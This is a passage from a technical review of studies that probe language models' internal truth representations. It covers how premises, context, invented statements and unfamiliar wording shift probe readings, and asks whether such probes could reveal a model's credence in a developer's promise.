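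The other set, from a dataset called SNLI, concerns pictures. The prompt tells the model that it is looking at a picture, though it receives only text. The premise might describe four children playing in some water, and the hypothesis might be that the children are wet. The model cannot check the description, so it is an unverifiable claim, like the developer's promise.

To affirm or deny a sentence, the prompt quotes it and adds that it is "correct" or "incorrect". Schouten and colleagues chose this wording because "Four children are not playing in some water" still implies that there are four children. They applied the probe at the full stop after "correct" or "incorrect", and combined both versions of the hypothesis into one reading:

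p(h) = ½ (1 − p(h⁻) + p(h⁺))

If the probe gives 0.7 to "the children are wet" followed by "correct" and 0.4 to the same words followed by "incorrect", the combined reading is ½ (1 − 0.4 + 0.7) = 0.65.

Each hypothesis appeared alone, after the affirmed premise, after the denied premise, after an unrelated premise, and after a premise with every word replaced by random letters. The unrelated science premises were facts listed in EntailmentBank as possibly relevant but left out of the explanation. Some were still somewhat relevant. For example, a question about fog came with the statement that clouds and dust block visible light. For hypotheses about pictures, the unrelated premise described a second picture, because two very different descriptions of the same picture are unlikely to both be true.

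The probes included mass-mean, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, which gave unstable results on these data. Schouten and colleagues therefore added a variant, contrast-consistent reflection. It looks for a direction θ, of length 1, such that a mirror perpendicular to θ turns the activation of the negated statement, x⁻, into that of the affirmed one, x⁺. Training minimises the average of

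‖x⁺ − (I − 2θθᵀ)x⁻‖²

where I is the matrix that leaves every activation unchanged. They fitted each kind of probe twice, once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise.

### The premise effect and the error scores

The premise effect, PE, is the change in the reading when the affirmed premise comes first:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Here q⁺ is the affirmed premise. With q⁻ for the denied premise, q′ for an unrelated one and q̃ for a scrambled one, the four error scores are

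E1 = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE|

E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|

E3 = max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

Dividing by the premise effect makes probes comparable even if some respond more strongly to context than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe's reading for a hypothesis is 0.50 alone, 0.80 after the affirmed premise, 0.35 after the denied premise and 0.62 after an unrelated premise. The premise effect is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The unrelated premise moved the reading by 0.12, so E2 is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4, meaning the irrelevant sentence had 40% of the effect of the relevant one. The denied premise moved the reading in the opposite direction from the affirmed premise, so E3 is 0. The readings after the affirmed and denied premises differ by 0.45, so E4 is 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5.

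E1 and E2 should both be 0, since neither random letters nor an irrelevant fact can affect whether the hypothesis is true. E3 and E4, by contrast, correspond to different accounts of how a model treats what it reads.

The account behind E3 is that the model treats what the prompt says about the premise as true. If the text affirms that December falls in New York's winter, the reading on "December" should rise, and if the text denies it, the reading should fall or at least not rise. Schouten and colleagues call this a conditional belief. The account behind E4 is that the model uses its own credence in the premise, which they call a marginal belief. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.9 that December falls in New York's winter, and would give the answer "December" a credence of 0.95 if that premise is true and 0.1 if it is false. Its credence in the answer is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 =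 0.865, whether the text affirms the premise or denies it. The premise can still have an effect by introducing a relevant consideration, but the words "correct" and "incorrect" should make no difference.

This distinction matters for a developer's promise because a model would believe any developer if it took every assertion as true, and no developer if it relied only on its own view. In the next table, the invented readings stay at 0.50 for the statement alone and 0.80 after the affirmed premise, while the reading after the denied premise varies.

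| Reading after the denied premise | E3 | E4 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 1.5 | The denial counts against the hypothesis |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | The denial cancels the premise's support |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 | The denial cancels part of the support |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | The denial makes no difference |
| 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.33 | The denial helps more than the affirmation, which neither account allows |

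The accounts conflict, so a coherent probe can't score low on both. A low E4 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any reading that ignores the words "correct" and "incorrect" will produce one, whether or not the model itself represents the claim as true or false.

### How the readings moved

The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, which used the same science prompts but mentioned only one picture in its picture prompts. An unrelated description could therefore reasonably lower the reading, which makes the E2 scores for pictures hard to interpret. Each row describes the layer where a logistic regression probe was most accurate. The readings are averages for hypotheses that the premise supports.

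| Prompts and model | Probe fitted on | After affirmed premise | After denied premise | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 7B | Hypotheses alone | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science, 7B | Affirmed premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Science, 13B | Hypotheses alone | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.80 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| Science, 13B | Affirmed premises | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
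| Pictures, 7B | Hypotheses alone | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Pictures, 7B | Affirmed premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Pictures, 13B | Hypotheses alone | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Pictures, 13B | Affirmed premises | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Relevant premises clearly moved the readings in the right direction. In the 7B model, the science probe fitted with premises averaged 0.92 on supported hypotheses and 0.10 on contradicted ones. A probe that only detected the word "correct" in the premise would have raised both averages. The probe fitted without premises also responded to them, averaging 0.78 and 0.24. The models therefore do not represent prior knowledge and what the context supports in fully separate directions. Schouten and colleagues also found no layer of Llama 2 7B at which a probe performed better than chance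 and was unaffected by the premises, so no layer gave a reading of the model's prior belief alone.

Irrelevant text also moved the readings. For the probes fitted on science hypotheses alone, random letters had about as large an effect as the real premise in the 7B model, and 1.8 times as large in the 13B model. Fitting the probe on prompts with premises cut this to about half. E1 and E2 count movement in either direction, so these scores don't mean that the random letters made hypotheses look true. But a researcher who puts a promise in a prompt and sees the next reading change by 0.1 learns very little without a control sentence of similar length and form.

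Denying a premise removed most of its effect on science questions, and E3 was close to 0 for the probes fitted with premises. But denial had little effect on pictures. For hypotheses that fitted the description, the 13B model's reading averaged 0.88 when the description was called incorrect in the prompt and 0.96 when it was called correct.

It makes little sense to interpret the picture readings as the model's own view of the premise, even though they fit the definition above, because the model never received a picture to have a view of. Without relying on the description, the model should assign a low probability to a random photograph showing four children playing in water, and the description should barely have affected the reading. Something else about the description must have raised the reading.

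The probe may still be measuring credence, because calling a description "incorrect" does not deny every part of it. A description of four children is incorrect if there are five, but the five may still be wet. Alternatively, the probe may respond to overlap in content, so that a sentence about children and water raises the score of "the children are wet" whatever the prompt says about the sentence's accuracy. The probe would then be measuring something closer to textual plausibility than to credence. Probes fitted on hypotheses alone showed the same pattern, so it did not arise only because the other probes had learned to match hypotheses to premises.

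This is the study's most worrying result for reading a model's view of a promise. The picture descriptions are the only claims there that the model cannot check, and it cannot check a promise either. The probe's reading on "The charity will receive $10,000" could rise after "The developer's promise to pay is genuine" and almost as much after "The developer's promise to pay is fake". An experiment that used only the "genuine" premise would make the probe appear to respond to evidence.

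The picture data are also flawed because the wording of a hypothesis often reveals whether it fits its picture. The contrast-consistent reflection probe, fitted on hypotheses alone, reached 63% accuracy in the 7B model although it barely responded to the premises. Part of any probe's accuracy on these data may therefore come from the wording of the hypotheses.

Doubling the model's size did not reliably reduce the errors. In the later layers of OLMo, the instruction-tuned version had a stronger tendency towards E4 errors than the untuned one, so its readings depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. The same change would also appear if tuning had taught the model what answer a user expects after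 asserting the premise. This ambiguity is important because almost everyone who makes a promise to an AI system will make it to a tuned model.

### Moving the premise along the truth direction

Changing the text of a premise changes many things at once, so Schouten and colleagues also kept the text fixed and changed the activations. In Llama 2 13B, they took an affirmed science premise and moved its activations along the truth direction, from true towards false, by the distance between the average true and the average false statement. They made this change in layers 8 to 14, over the word "correct" and the full stop after it, and then measured the hypothesis along the same direction.

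As expected, the readings fell for hypotheses that the premise supported and rose for hypotheses that it contradicted. The largest average change was about ten percentage points. Moving the premise along the mass-mean or reflection direction had more effect than moving it along the logistic regression direction, which agrees with what Marks and Tegmark found when they steered answers.

So the model uses the position of a premise along the direction, or something close to it, to work out what follows from the premise. This goes some way towards meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a model must use a belief-like representation, and it shows that use within the model's reasoning, without relying on a final "yes" or "no".

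Ten points is a modest effect, however. In the same model, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the text lowered the average mass-mean reading on supported hypotheses from 0.86 to 0.58 at the layer where that probe was most accurate. This rough comparison suggests that much of a premise's influence operates through other mechanisms.

The intervention may have affected the hypothesis by changing what the prompt asserts about the premise, rather than whether the model believes it. The activations over "correct" must record what the prompt says about the premise, so pushing them towards false may have had the same effect as editing the word. A cleaner experiment would state the premise with no verdict attached and move the activations over its full stop. For the promise, that would mean pushing "We will pay $10,000" towards false and checking whether "The charity will have more to spend next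 year" also moves towards false.

### How context turns and stretches the truth vector

All of these probes use one fixed direction, so they cannot track the model's truth direction if context turns it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured this turning in four newer instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B.

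For each statement they wrote four prompts, which told the model to support or refute the statement, with or without a relevant passage. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. The activation before a true answer minus the activation before a false one is the statement's truth vector, written v₀ without the passage and v₁ with it. They then compared the two vectors by angle and by length:

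angle = arccos( v₀ · v₁ / (|v₀| |v₁|) )

relative length = |v₁| / |v₀|

Suppose that the truth vector is v₀ = (3, 1) without the passage and v₁ = (2, 4) with it. Their dot product is 10 and their lengths are √10 and √20, so the angle between them is 45° and the relative length is about 1.41. A frozen probe that reads along (3, 1) separates the true answer from the false one by (3, 1) · (3, 1) = 10 without the passage and by (3, 1) · (2, 4) = 10 with it, so it detects neither the turn nor the growth.

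In the early layers, the vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers, from about layer 9 to a minimum near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral, and at later layers in the two smaller models. It then stayed flat or grew again, depending on the data, and never reached zero. The middle layers are therefore the natural place to try a frozen probe on new prompts, if it transfers at all. Adarsh and colleagues found that probe accuracy often peaked there.

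Context also tended to lengthen the vector. In Llama's last layer, the length grew significantly for seven of the eight sets of statements. But Mistral's vectors shortened on two sets of fact-checks, about politics and science, to 0.85 and 0.87 of their length without context.

The passages in the study came from fact-checks, film synopses, lobbying bills and a dataset called ConflictQA, which pairs statements with passages that agree or disagree with what language models usually know. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, a contradicting passage turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did, while an agreeing passage turned it between 10 degrees less and 2.5 degrees more. When the passage contradicted the model's knowledge, the angle grew again in the later layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.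 Adarsh and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the model is still processing the conflict.

Relevant text did not always affect the vector differently from random text. When it did, the difference was mostly in how far the vector turned in the two larger models and in how much it lengthened in the two smaller ones. On the lobbying bills, which are very hard to read, relevant passages often turned the vector less than random ones. Even so, these newer models seem to distinguish relevant context better than Llama 2's high E1 and E2 scores would suggest, though the measurements differ too much for a direct comparison.

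The term "truth vector" overstates what the method measures. The prompt specifies which answer to give, so the activations come from a model about to write that answer. The truth label determines only which activation is subtracted from the other. For each statement, this order is the same with and without the passage, so reversing every label would reverse both vectors without changing the angle between them or their relative length. The measurements capture how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. This may be related to belief, but it is at least as closely related to the expected answer.

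Adarsh and colleagues also steered the models along mass-mean directions, which do depend on the labels. With context in the prompt, steering reversed every test answer in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM. In Qwen it reversed all of them when the passage agreed with the model's knowledge, but only 11% when the passage contradicted it. The directions evidently control answers in at least three of the models. But the angles were only weakly related to the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False", and the relative lengths were related more strongly but inconsistently. A large turn in the vector is therefore poor evidence that a passage has changed the model's answer, let alone what the model represents as true.

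The study also kept only the statements for which a model obeyed all four prompts. Llama obeyed about 51% of the time when given a contradicting passage and about 41% when given an agreeing one. The excluded cases in which it disobeyed might have been better evidence of its credence than the cases in which it obeyed.

### Passages, worked examples and instructions

A more direct test is whether a frozen probe fitted on plain facts can be used to identify what a passage in the prompt supports. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B. It trained probes on one-line statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventors, then used them to score answers to science questions and yes-no questions that came with a passage, as well as one-sentence summaries of news articles. Some summaries contained errors that language models had introduced.

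The probes ranked right answers above wrong ones on all three tasks, and adding the answer options or worked examples generally helped. On the first two tasks, the answer the passage supports is usually also true in the world, so a probe could succeed by detecting what the model learned in training. The summaries are a better test because the details of a particular news story are often unavailable elsewhere. They come closest to testing an unverifiable claim, although the articles are presumably all genuine and gave the model no reason to represent them as false. Statements about invented entities would remove the overlap with prior knowledge.

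Another experiment in the paper put worked examples with wrong answers into the prompt. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the probes did almost equally well whether all five examples were right or only the first two were. Their readings reflected the final answer, with the earlier ones serving as context. This is consistent with the large effect of irrelevant premises on Llama 2 if adding text shifts the readings but the truth of that text matters little. Worked examples of either kind improved accuracy on the exam, which fits this explanation.

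That would reassure a researcher who worries that one falsehood in a prompt will corrupt every later reading. It also counts against a simple version of Ravfogel and colleagues' suggestion that the truth direction partly encodes whether the surrounding text is reliable. Three wrong answers in a row should make a text look unreliable, yet the readings hardly changed. However, the examples were unrelated to the final question, and long conversations, in which readings can flip, may be a harder test than five short examples.

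The same paper gives a reason to discount some of the errors in Llama 2. Its probes on Llama 2 7B, fitted on affirmative sentences, failed on the negated versions in all six subjects, while those on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded in all six. In Llama 2 7B, true and false statements separated well only for Spanish translations. Schouten and colleagues were measuring coherence in a model that barely had a consistent truth direction, and repeating the experiment on a strong current model might produce much lower error scores. That may not hold for the picture result, though, because it was more pronounced in the larger of the two Llama models.

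Instructions can change a probe's reading without supplying any evidence. Poulis and colleagues also tested how well their probes for bare statements worked when the prompt asked "Is the following correct?". Performance dropped sharply at some layers for simple and negated city facts, and it was consistently much worse for statements that required counting cities. Performance dropped less for arithmetic probes. The final token was a full stop in one prompt and a colon in the other, but replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results.

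Asking for a verdict also improved transfer between subjects. Probes fitted on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, transferred to city facts with an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt contained no instruction, and 1.0 when it asked for an evaluation. Probes fitted on sums with two operations transferred only weakly without the instruction and reached 0.96 with it. The instruction seems to make the models represent their judgements on different subjects more similarly. Poulis and colleagues tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and did not examine the models' outputs, so it is unclear whether the answers changed along with the probe directions.

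Schouten and colleagues used prompts that called every premise and hypothesis "correct" or "incorrect", which already resembles a request for evaluation. A developer who writes "We will pay $10,000" adds no such label, so a probe that works on labeled prompts may be reading a different direction from the one that the plain promise activates. Experiments can avoid this problem by keeping the instructions identical in every condition and changing only the premise.

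### Why a premise effect does not measure trust

Even a probe with perfect error scores would not show how far the model trusts the person who states the premise. Suppose the premise is "The developer will pay $10,000", the hypothesis is "The charity will have more to spend next year", and the probe reads the model's credences exactly. The model's credence in the hypothesis is 0.9 if the payment happens and 0.2 if it does not. Its initial credence in the payment is 0.5, so its credence in the hypothesis without the premise is 0.55.

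A model that treats the prompt as fully reliable assigns the claim about the payment a credence of 1 when the prompt affirms it and 0 when the prompt denies it. A model that gives the prompt less weight moves only to 0.7 and 0.3.

| Model | Alone | After affirmed premise | After denied premise | Premise effect | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts completely | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | 2 |
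| Wary | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0 | 2 |

The error scores are identical because dividing by the premise effect removes the difference that matters. The premise effects differ, but a small effect has several possible causes. A completely trusting model would also show an effect of 0.14 if it represented the payment as less important to the charity's budget, with 0.69 in place of 0.9 and 0.41 in place of 0.2.

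None of these experiments varied the source, so they cannot show that a probe reading changed because the model treated the source as credible. Schouten and colleagues' premises have no speaker, and the passages in the later studies give no sign of who wrote them or why. The results do show that context changes probe readings, often in line with its meaning, and that the model makes some use of the probed direction.

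A researcher could improve the design by giving the same model the same premise from two sources and dividing one premise effect by the other. The division would cancel out how much the payment matters to the budget. In the example, the ratio would be 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4. The result would still need a control for any shift caused by naming the source, since random letters alone moved the readings in Llama 2.

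## Experiments with statements the model cannot check

A model cannot check the developer's promise, nor could it check the picture descriptions in Schouten and colleagues' experiments. Several groups have since studied a purer case of the same problem, statements about things that do not exist. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is easy to read, but researchers made up both names, so a model has almost certainly learned nothing about either place. A probe reading that tracks credence should reflect this lack of evidence, while one that tracks textual plausibility should depend on how natural the sentence looks.

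### Why a true-or-false probe scores everything

A linear probe gives a score to any activation, including one from a promise, a question or a string of random letters. If every training example was labeled either true or false, no score can mean "neither".

In the toy model used earlier, the average false statement is at (1, 1), the average true one is at (4, 2), and the truth direction is (3, 1). Suppose the promise to donate gives the activation (2.5, 1.5), halfway between the averages, and a promise not to retrain the model gives (1.5, 4.5). After subtracting the midpoint, the activations are (0, 0) and (−1, 3). The dot product with (3, 1) is 0 in both cases, so both promises score 0.5. But the activation for the retraining promise resembles neither group, because it is √10 from the midpoint, as far as the average true statement is from the average false one.

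A score of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate true from false among activations of that kind, an ambiguity that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) describe in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. A statement outside the probe's range can also score far from 0.5. For example, an activation of (3, 6) would score 1.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, above the average true statement, without closely resembling the activations of true statements. A researcher who probes a promise should therefore also report how far its activation is from those of the known truths and falsehoods.

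### A probe with a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trace the problem to three assumptions behind earlier probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, which leaves no place for statements the model represents as neither true nor false. The second is that a researcher's labels match what the model learned in training. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for classifying the statement as false. The third is that the last token's activations show whether the model represents the statement as true, although they may not include everything the model computed at earlier tokens.

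They propose three classes instead. A statement φ counts as true for a model with knowledge K when P(φ | K) reaches a threshold, and as false when P(not φ | K) does. If both fall short, φ is "neither". With both thresholds at 0.8, a developer's promise that the model held with a credence of 0.6 would be "neither".

The sAwMIL probe reads every token in a sentence. It first finds the tokens that best distinguish one class from the rest, keeping only those in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A second classifier then learns from the selected tokens. There is one such classifier for each of the three classes, and a formula converts their outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Conformal prediction then uses held-out labelled statements to produce a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. That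 rate is guaranteed only for statements like the held-out ones, so the guarantee does not apply to a promise.

The training statements concern the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each subject has true statements, false ones and "neither" ones with invented names, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also added conformal prediction to the older two-way probes so that these could abstain, but the probes often still confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. The three-way probe did much better and transferred better to subjects outside its training data. When the researchers asked the models directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, called too many statements false.

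The probe's direction also affected the model's output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped a sentence just before its answer, as in "The city of Riga is in", and moved the activation there along the truth direction. They compared the change in the probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending of the same length, to separate an effect on truth from a general disturbance. The standardised effect was 0.44 for the three-way probe's "true" direction, 0.41 for the method from *Truth is Universal* and 0.16 for the mass-mean direction.

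They conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as simple opposites, because the probe's "true" and "false" directions did not point in opposite ways. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the "true" classifier has to separate true statements from invented ones as well as from false ones, which tilts its direction. If the invented statements are added to the earlier toy example with an average of (1.5, 4.5), the average for true statements minus the average of the other two groups is (2.75, −0.75). The same calculation for false statements gives (−1.75, −2.25). The cosine between these directions is about −0.38, far from the −1 of perfect opposites, even though truth and falsehood are symmetrical about their midpoint in the example. The finding does support a separate signal for invented statements.

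It is less clear what that signal means for a promise. A careful reader who has never heard of Staakess would give low credence to the statement that it is in a particular country and high credence to the negation. Yet Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label both "neither", so the third class seems to represent a lack of information rather than a middling credence.

The probe's "neither" label might also reflect only unusual words. Later work with the same statements measured the probability each model assigned to the tokens of the names. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.24 for true statements about cities, 0.23 for false ones and 0.02 for those with invented names. A classifier could pick out the statements with invented names from their improbable text alone. "We will give $10,000 to a charity you choose" consists of ordinary words, so the probe might not label it "neither" even if the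 model had no information about whether the developer would pay.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements may not capture how models represent ambiguous or context-dependent facts. A better third class for this purpose would contain statements about unknown facts in familiar words, like Herrmann and Levinstein's example about the stars in the Milky Way. If a probe trained on these also classified the promise as "neither", unfamiliar vocabulary could not be the reason.

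### Relabelling invented and fictional statements

A series of studies from the same research group examines how firmly a probe separates true statements from all others. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) used the three-way probe and the same three subjects, and added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". These statements are not true of the real world, but they are familiar because they probably appeared in the model's training data.

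Dies and colleagues trained a baseline probe with only real truths labelled as true. They then relabelled one group of uncheckable statements as true, retrained the probe, and tested both versions on held-out real truths. A truth is a "retraction" if only the baseline probe classified it as true, and an "expansion" if only the retrained probe did. As a control, they relabelled random activations that matched the model's own in average and spread.

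The results have changed greatly between versions of the paper. An early version, with sixteen models, reported that up to 40% of judgements flipped. The comparison below is between a version whose highest figure is 32.7% and the latest version, which covers 21 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Its figures are retractions as a percentage of all the true test statements. The latest version uses two sets of invented statements, one with letter patterns modelled on real names and the other on fictional names, so its results are given as a range where the two sets differ.

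| Group relabelled as true | Cities: earlier | Cities: latest | Medicines: earlier | Medicines: latest | Words: earlier | Words: latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 2.1 | 0.7–0.9 | 4.5 | 2.7–2.8 | 32.7 | 4.1–4.7 |
| Familiar fiction | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Random activations | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

For words, the number of retractions fell from 3,233 to 522 even though the later total covers the same sixteen models plus five more, so the added models cannot explain the drop. A change in the training labels may have contributed. In the latest version, when one set of invented statements is labeled true, the other is still labeled not true, so the probe is trained on examples of invented names on both sides of its boundary.

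Dies and colleagues still conclude that unfamiliar statements generally cause more instability than familiar fiction, but the latest probe results offer little support for this. Invented names caused fewer retractions than fiction for cities and about as many for words. For medicines, they caused no more retractions than random activations did. The large early figures are therefore poor evidence that a model's representation of ordinary facts is fragile.

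For words, relabelling the invented statements modelled on real names made the probe accept about 60% of the truths that the baseline had rejected, compared with 21% for random activations. These rejected truths seem to have activations similar to those of statements about unknown things, so a probe that accepted the unknown statements also accepted many of the truths. Statements with rare words, technical terms or ambiguous names also tended to be unstable, which fits this explanation.

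The language model's activations stayed the same throughout these changes, and only the labels given to the probe differed. A retraction therefore shows that the probe's boundary moved when a researcher redefined "true", but for a promise, the question is whether the activations change when the model reads it.

Dies and colleagues came closer to this in a separate test of the models' answers. They put 100 statements from one group at the start of a prompt, then asked whether a factually true statement was true, false or neither. In the version of the paper with the 32.7% figure, a list of invented statements about cities made the models retract 59% of the truths they had accepted without it, and a list from fiction made them retract 43%. Retraction rates above 50% were also common in the latest version. Shorter lists gave the same general pattern, as did a baseline prompt that began with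 true statements.

The models' answers are much easier to disturb than the probe's boundary, but the two tests changed different things. A hundred lines about places like Staakess might lower a model's confidence in its knowledge of geography, or make the prompt resemble a quiz in which "neither" is often right. Applying a probe to the true statement after each list would help distinguish these possibilities, because the expected answer can change without lowering the model's credence in the statement. Dies and colleagues did not do this, since they read the activations without the lists.

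An earlier version also found that the activations of fiction were further from those of real truths and falsehoods than the activations of invented statements were. Models may therefore represent recognised fiction as a separate category. A model that interpreted the developer's offer as a made-up test scenario might represent the promise as part of a story, and a probe trained on true, false and invented statements would have no class for that.

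### A graded measure of stability

In September 2026, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, introduced a measure that leaves the definition of "true" alone. It asks whether support for a belief survives when the model considers it together with other statements. They probed sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is the belief and x is any test statement that the probe had not classed as false. The graded stability of P is the share of these sentences in which support stays above a threshold t:

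γ(P) = (number of x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x tested)

Suppose a model believes that the charity will get the money, and the threshold is 0.5. If support for this belief is measured alongside each of ten other statements and stays above 0.5 in eight cases, γ is 0.8. Dies and colleagues set the threshold separately for each model and subject, at the lowest support that the probe gave to any statement it classed as true.

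Across 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median of the models' average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. In the median model, the probability of a belief taken alone explained only 39 to 47% of the variation in its stability. The remaining variation was modestly correlated between models, at 0.23 to 0.31, so the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or unstable in different models.

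Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities and challenged each one three times in conversation. The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The estimates were imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. Movement in either direction counted, including when a model became surer of its answer.

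This is a better design than relabelling because the sentence changes, so the model's activations can change with it. But most pairs of test statements are unrelated. Learning that Surat is in India should not change the credence that Oslo is in Norway. For a coherent reader, nearly every belief would have a stability close to 1, and much of the shortfall here probably comes from irrelevant text disturbing the probe's reading. Schouten and colleagues found that unrelated premises caused this kind of disturbance in Llama 2.

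The measure is also poorly suited to evidence in favour of a claim. Under the logic that Dies and colleagues adopted, "Given x, P" is true only when P is true, so its score cannot coherently exceed P's own score. In the earlier example, an honest developer's promise raised a model's credence in the payment from 0.2 to 0.69, and a rise like that would count as incoherent on this measure. Dies and colleagues' second estimator avoids the problem by dividing by the cases where the conditional is either true or false. It ranked beliefs in broadly the same way, but its scores were compressed towards 1, so the absolute scores mean little outside the method that produced them.

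The readings were rarely exactly coherent. No more than 0.21% of the pairs in any model and subject satisfied all the rules, although the typical correction needed was small, at 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities and 6.2 for words. Dies and colleagues accept that calibrating a probe's output does not show that it is the model's own degree of confidence.

For the promise, the method would be most useful with a few relevant conditions instead of hundreds of unrelated ones. Support for "The charity will receive $10,000" should fall given "The company cancelled its donations" and barely change given "The company repainted its office". The difference in support between these two conditions would be more informative than an average over all statements the model does not reject.

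### Likely text and unfamiliar text

A truth probe could succeed on factual statements by detecting likely text, since true sentences may be more likely than false ones. Marks and Tegmark tested this by fitting probes on passages that are neither true nor false, half ending in a likely token and half in an unlikely one. These probes did better than chance at telling true statements from false ones on simple statements about cities, where the true ending is usually also the likely one. They generally did poorly on other statements, especially where the true statements were not the more likely text.

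Negated statements help separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the word "France" is a likely continuation because it so often appears near "Paris", but it makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore tend to rank false negated statements above true ones. Comparisons between numbers are also useful because their true and false versions are about equally likely. Probes fitted on true and false statements did better on both kinds of statement than probes fitted on likely text, so the models' activations must contain information about truth beyond the likelihood of the words.

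The token probabilities from the stability study support the same conclusion. True and false statements about cities had almost the same average token probability in every family of models, so a probe that separates them must use more than the probability of the names. But these experiments all concern facts that a model could have learned. They show that truth can influence a probe's reading when the model has the relevant knowledge, but leave open what influences it when the model has none. The reading for a promise, for example, may depend mostly on how plausible the promise is.

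The form of a sentence can also affect how well a probe works, even when the probe is tracking truth. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the results were by their perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, this is

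PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

A statement's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. For one family of models with public training data, Haller and colleagues confirmed that statements with higher perplexity contained phrases that were rarer in training.

They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On the original simple statements, all three of their methods separated true from false in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell steadily as the statements became less familiar. It fell faster when they asked the model for a verdict and used its output probabilities for "true" and "false" than when they used a probe on its activations. Performance also declined on questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form, so simple ignorance was not the cause. Larger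 Llama models seemed, if anything, slightly more sensitive to unfamiliar statements.

Because Haller and colleagues refitted their probes on the altered statements, a change in the truth direction cannot explain the decline. The model's internal distinction between true and false probably becomes weaker or harder to find in the altered statements. However, some of the alterations may have changed a statement's meaning or made it unclear. Heavy typos can turn one name into another, and a clumsy automatic negation may not have a clear truth value.

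In Haller and colleagues' study, unfamiliar wording made true and false statements harder to tell apart. Based on that result, we would expect clumsy wording to lower the readings for truths and raise them for falsehoods, leaving both near the middle. The simple plausibility explanation instead predicts lower readings for every clumsily worded statement. In a hypothetical example where a truth reads 0.9 and a falsehood 0.1 in ordinary wording, a clumsy rewrite might change the readings to 0.7 and 0 under the simple explanation, but to 0.7 and 0.3 under a loss of separation.

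This complicates the earlier proposal to test the probe by rewriting the promise in clumsy but clear English. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the probe could be tracking plausibility, or it could be tracking credence through a weakened signal. Rewriting known truths and falsehoods in the same clumsy style would help distinguish these explanations. If the truths' scores fall and the falsehoods' scores rise, the researcher can see where the promise's score lies between the two new averages. If both sets of scores fall, the wording is probably affecting the score directly.

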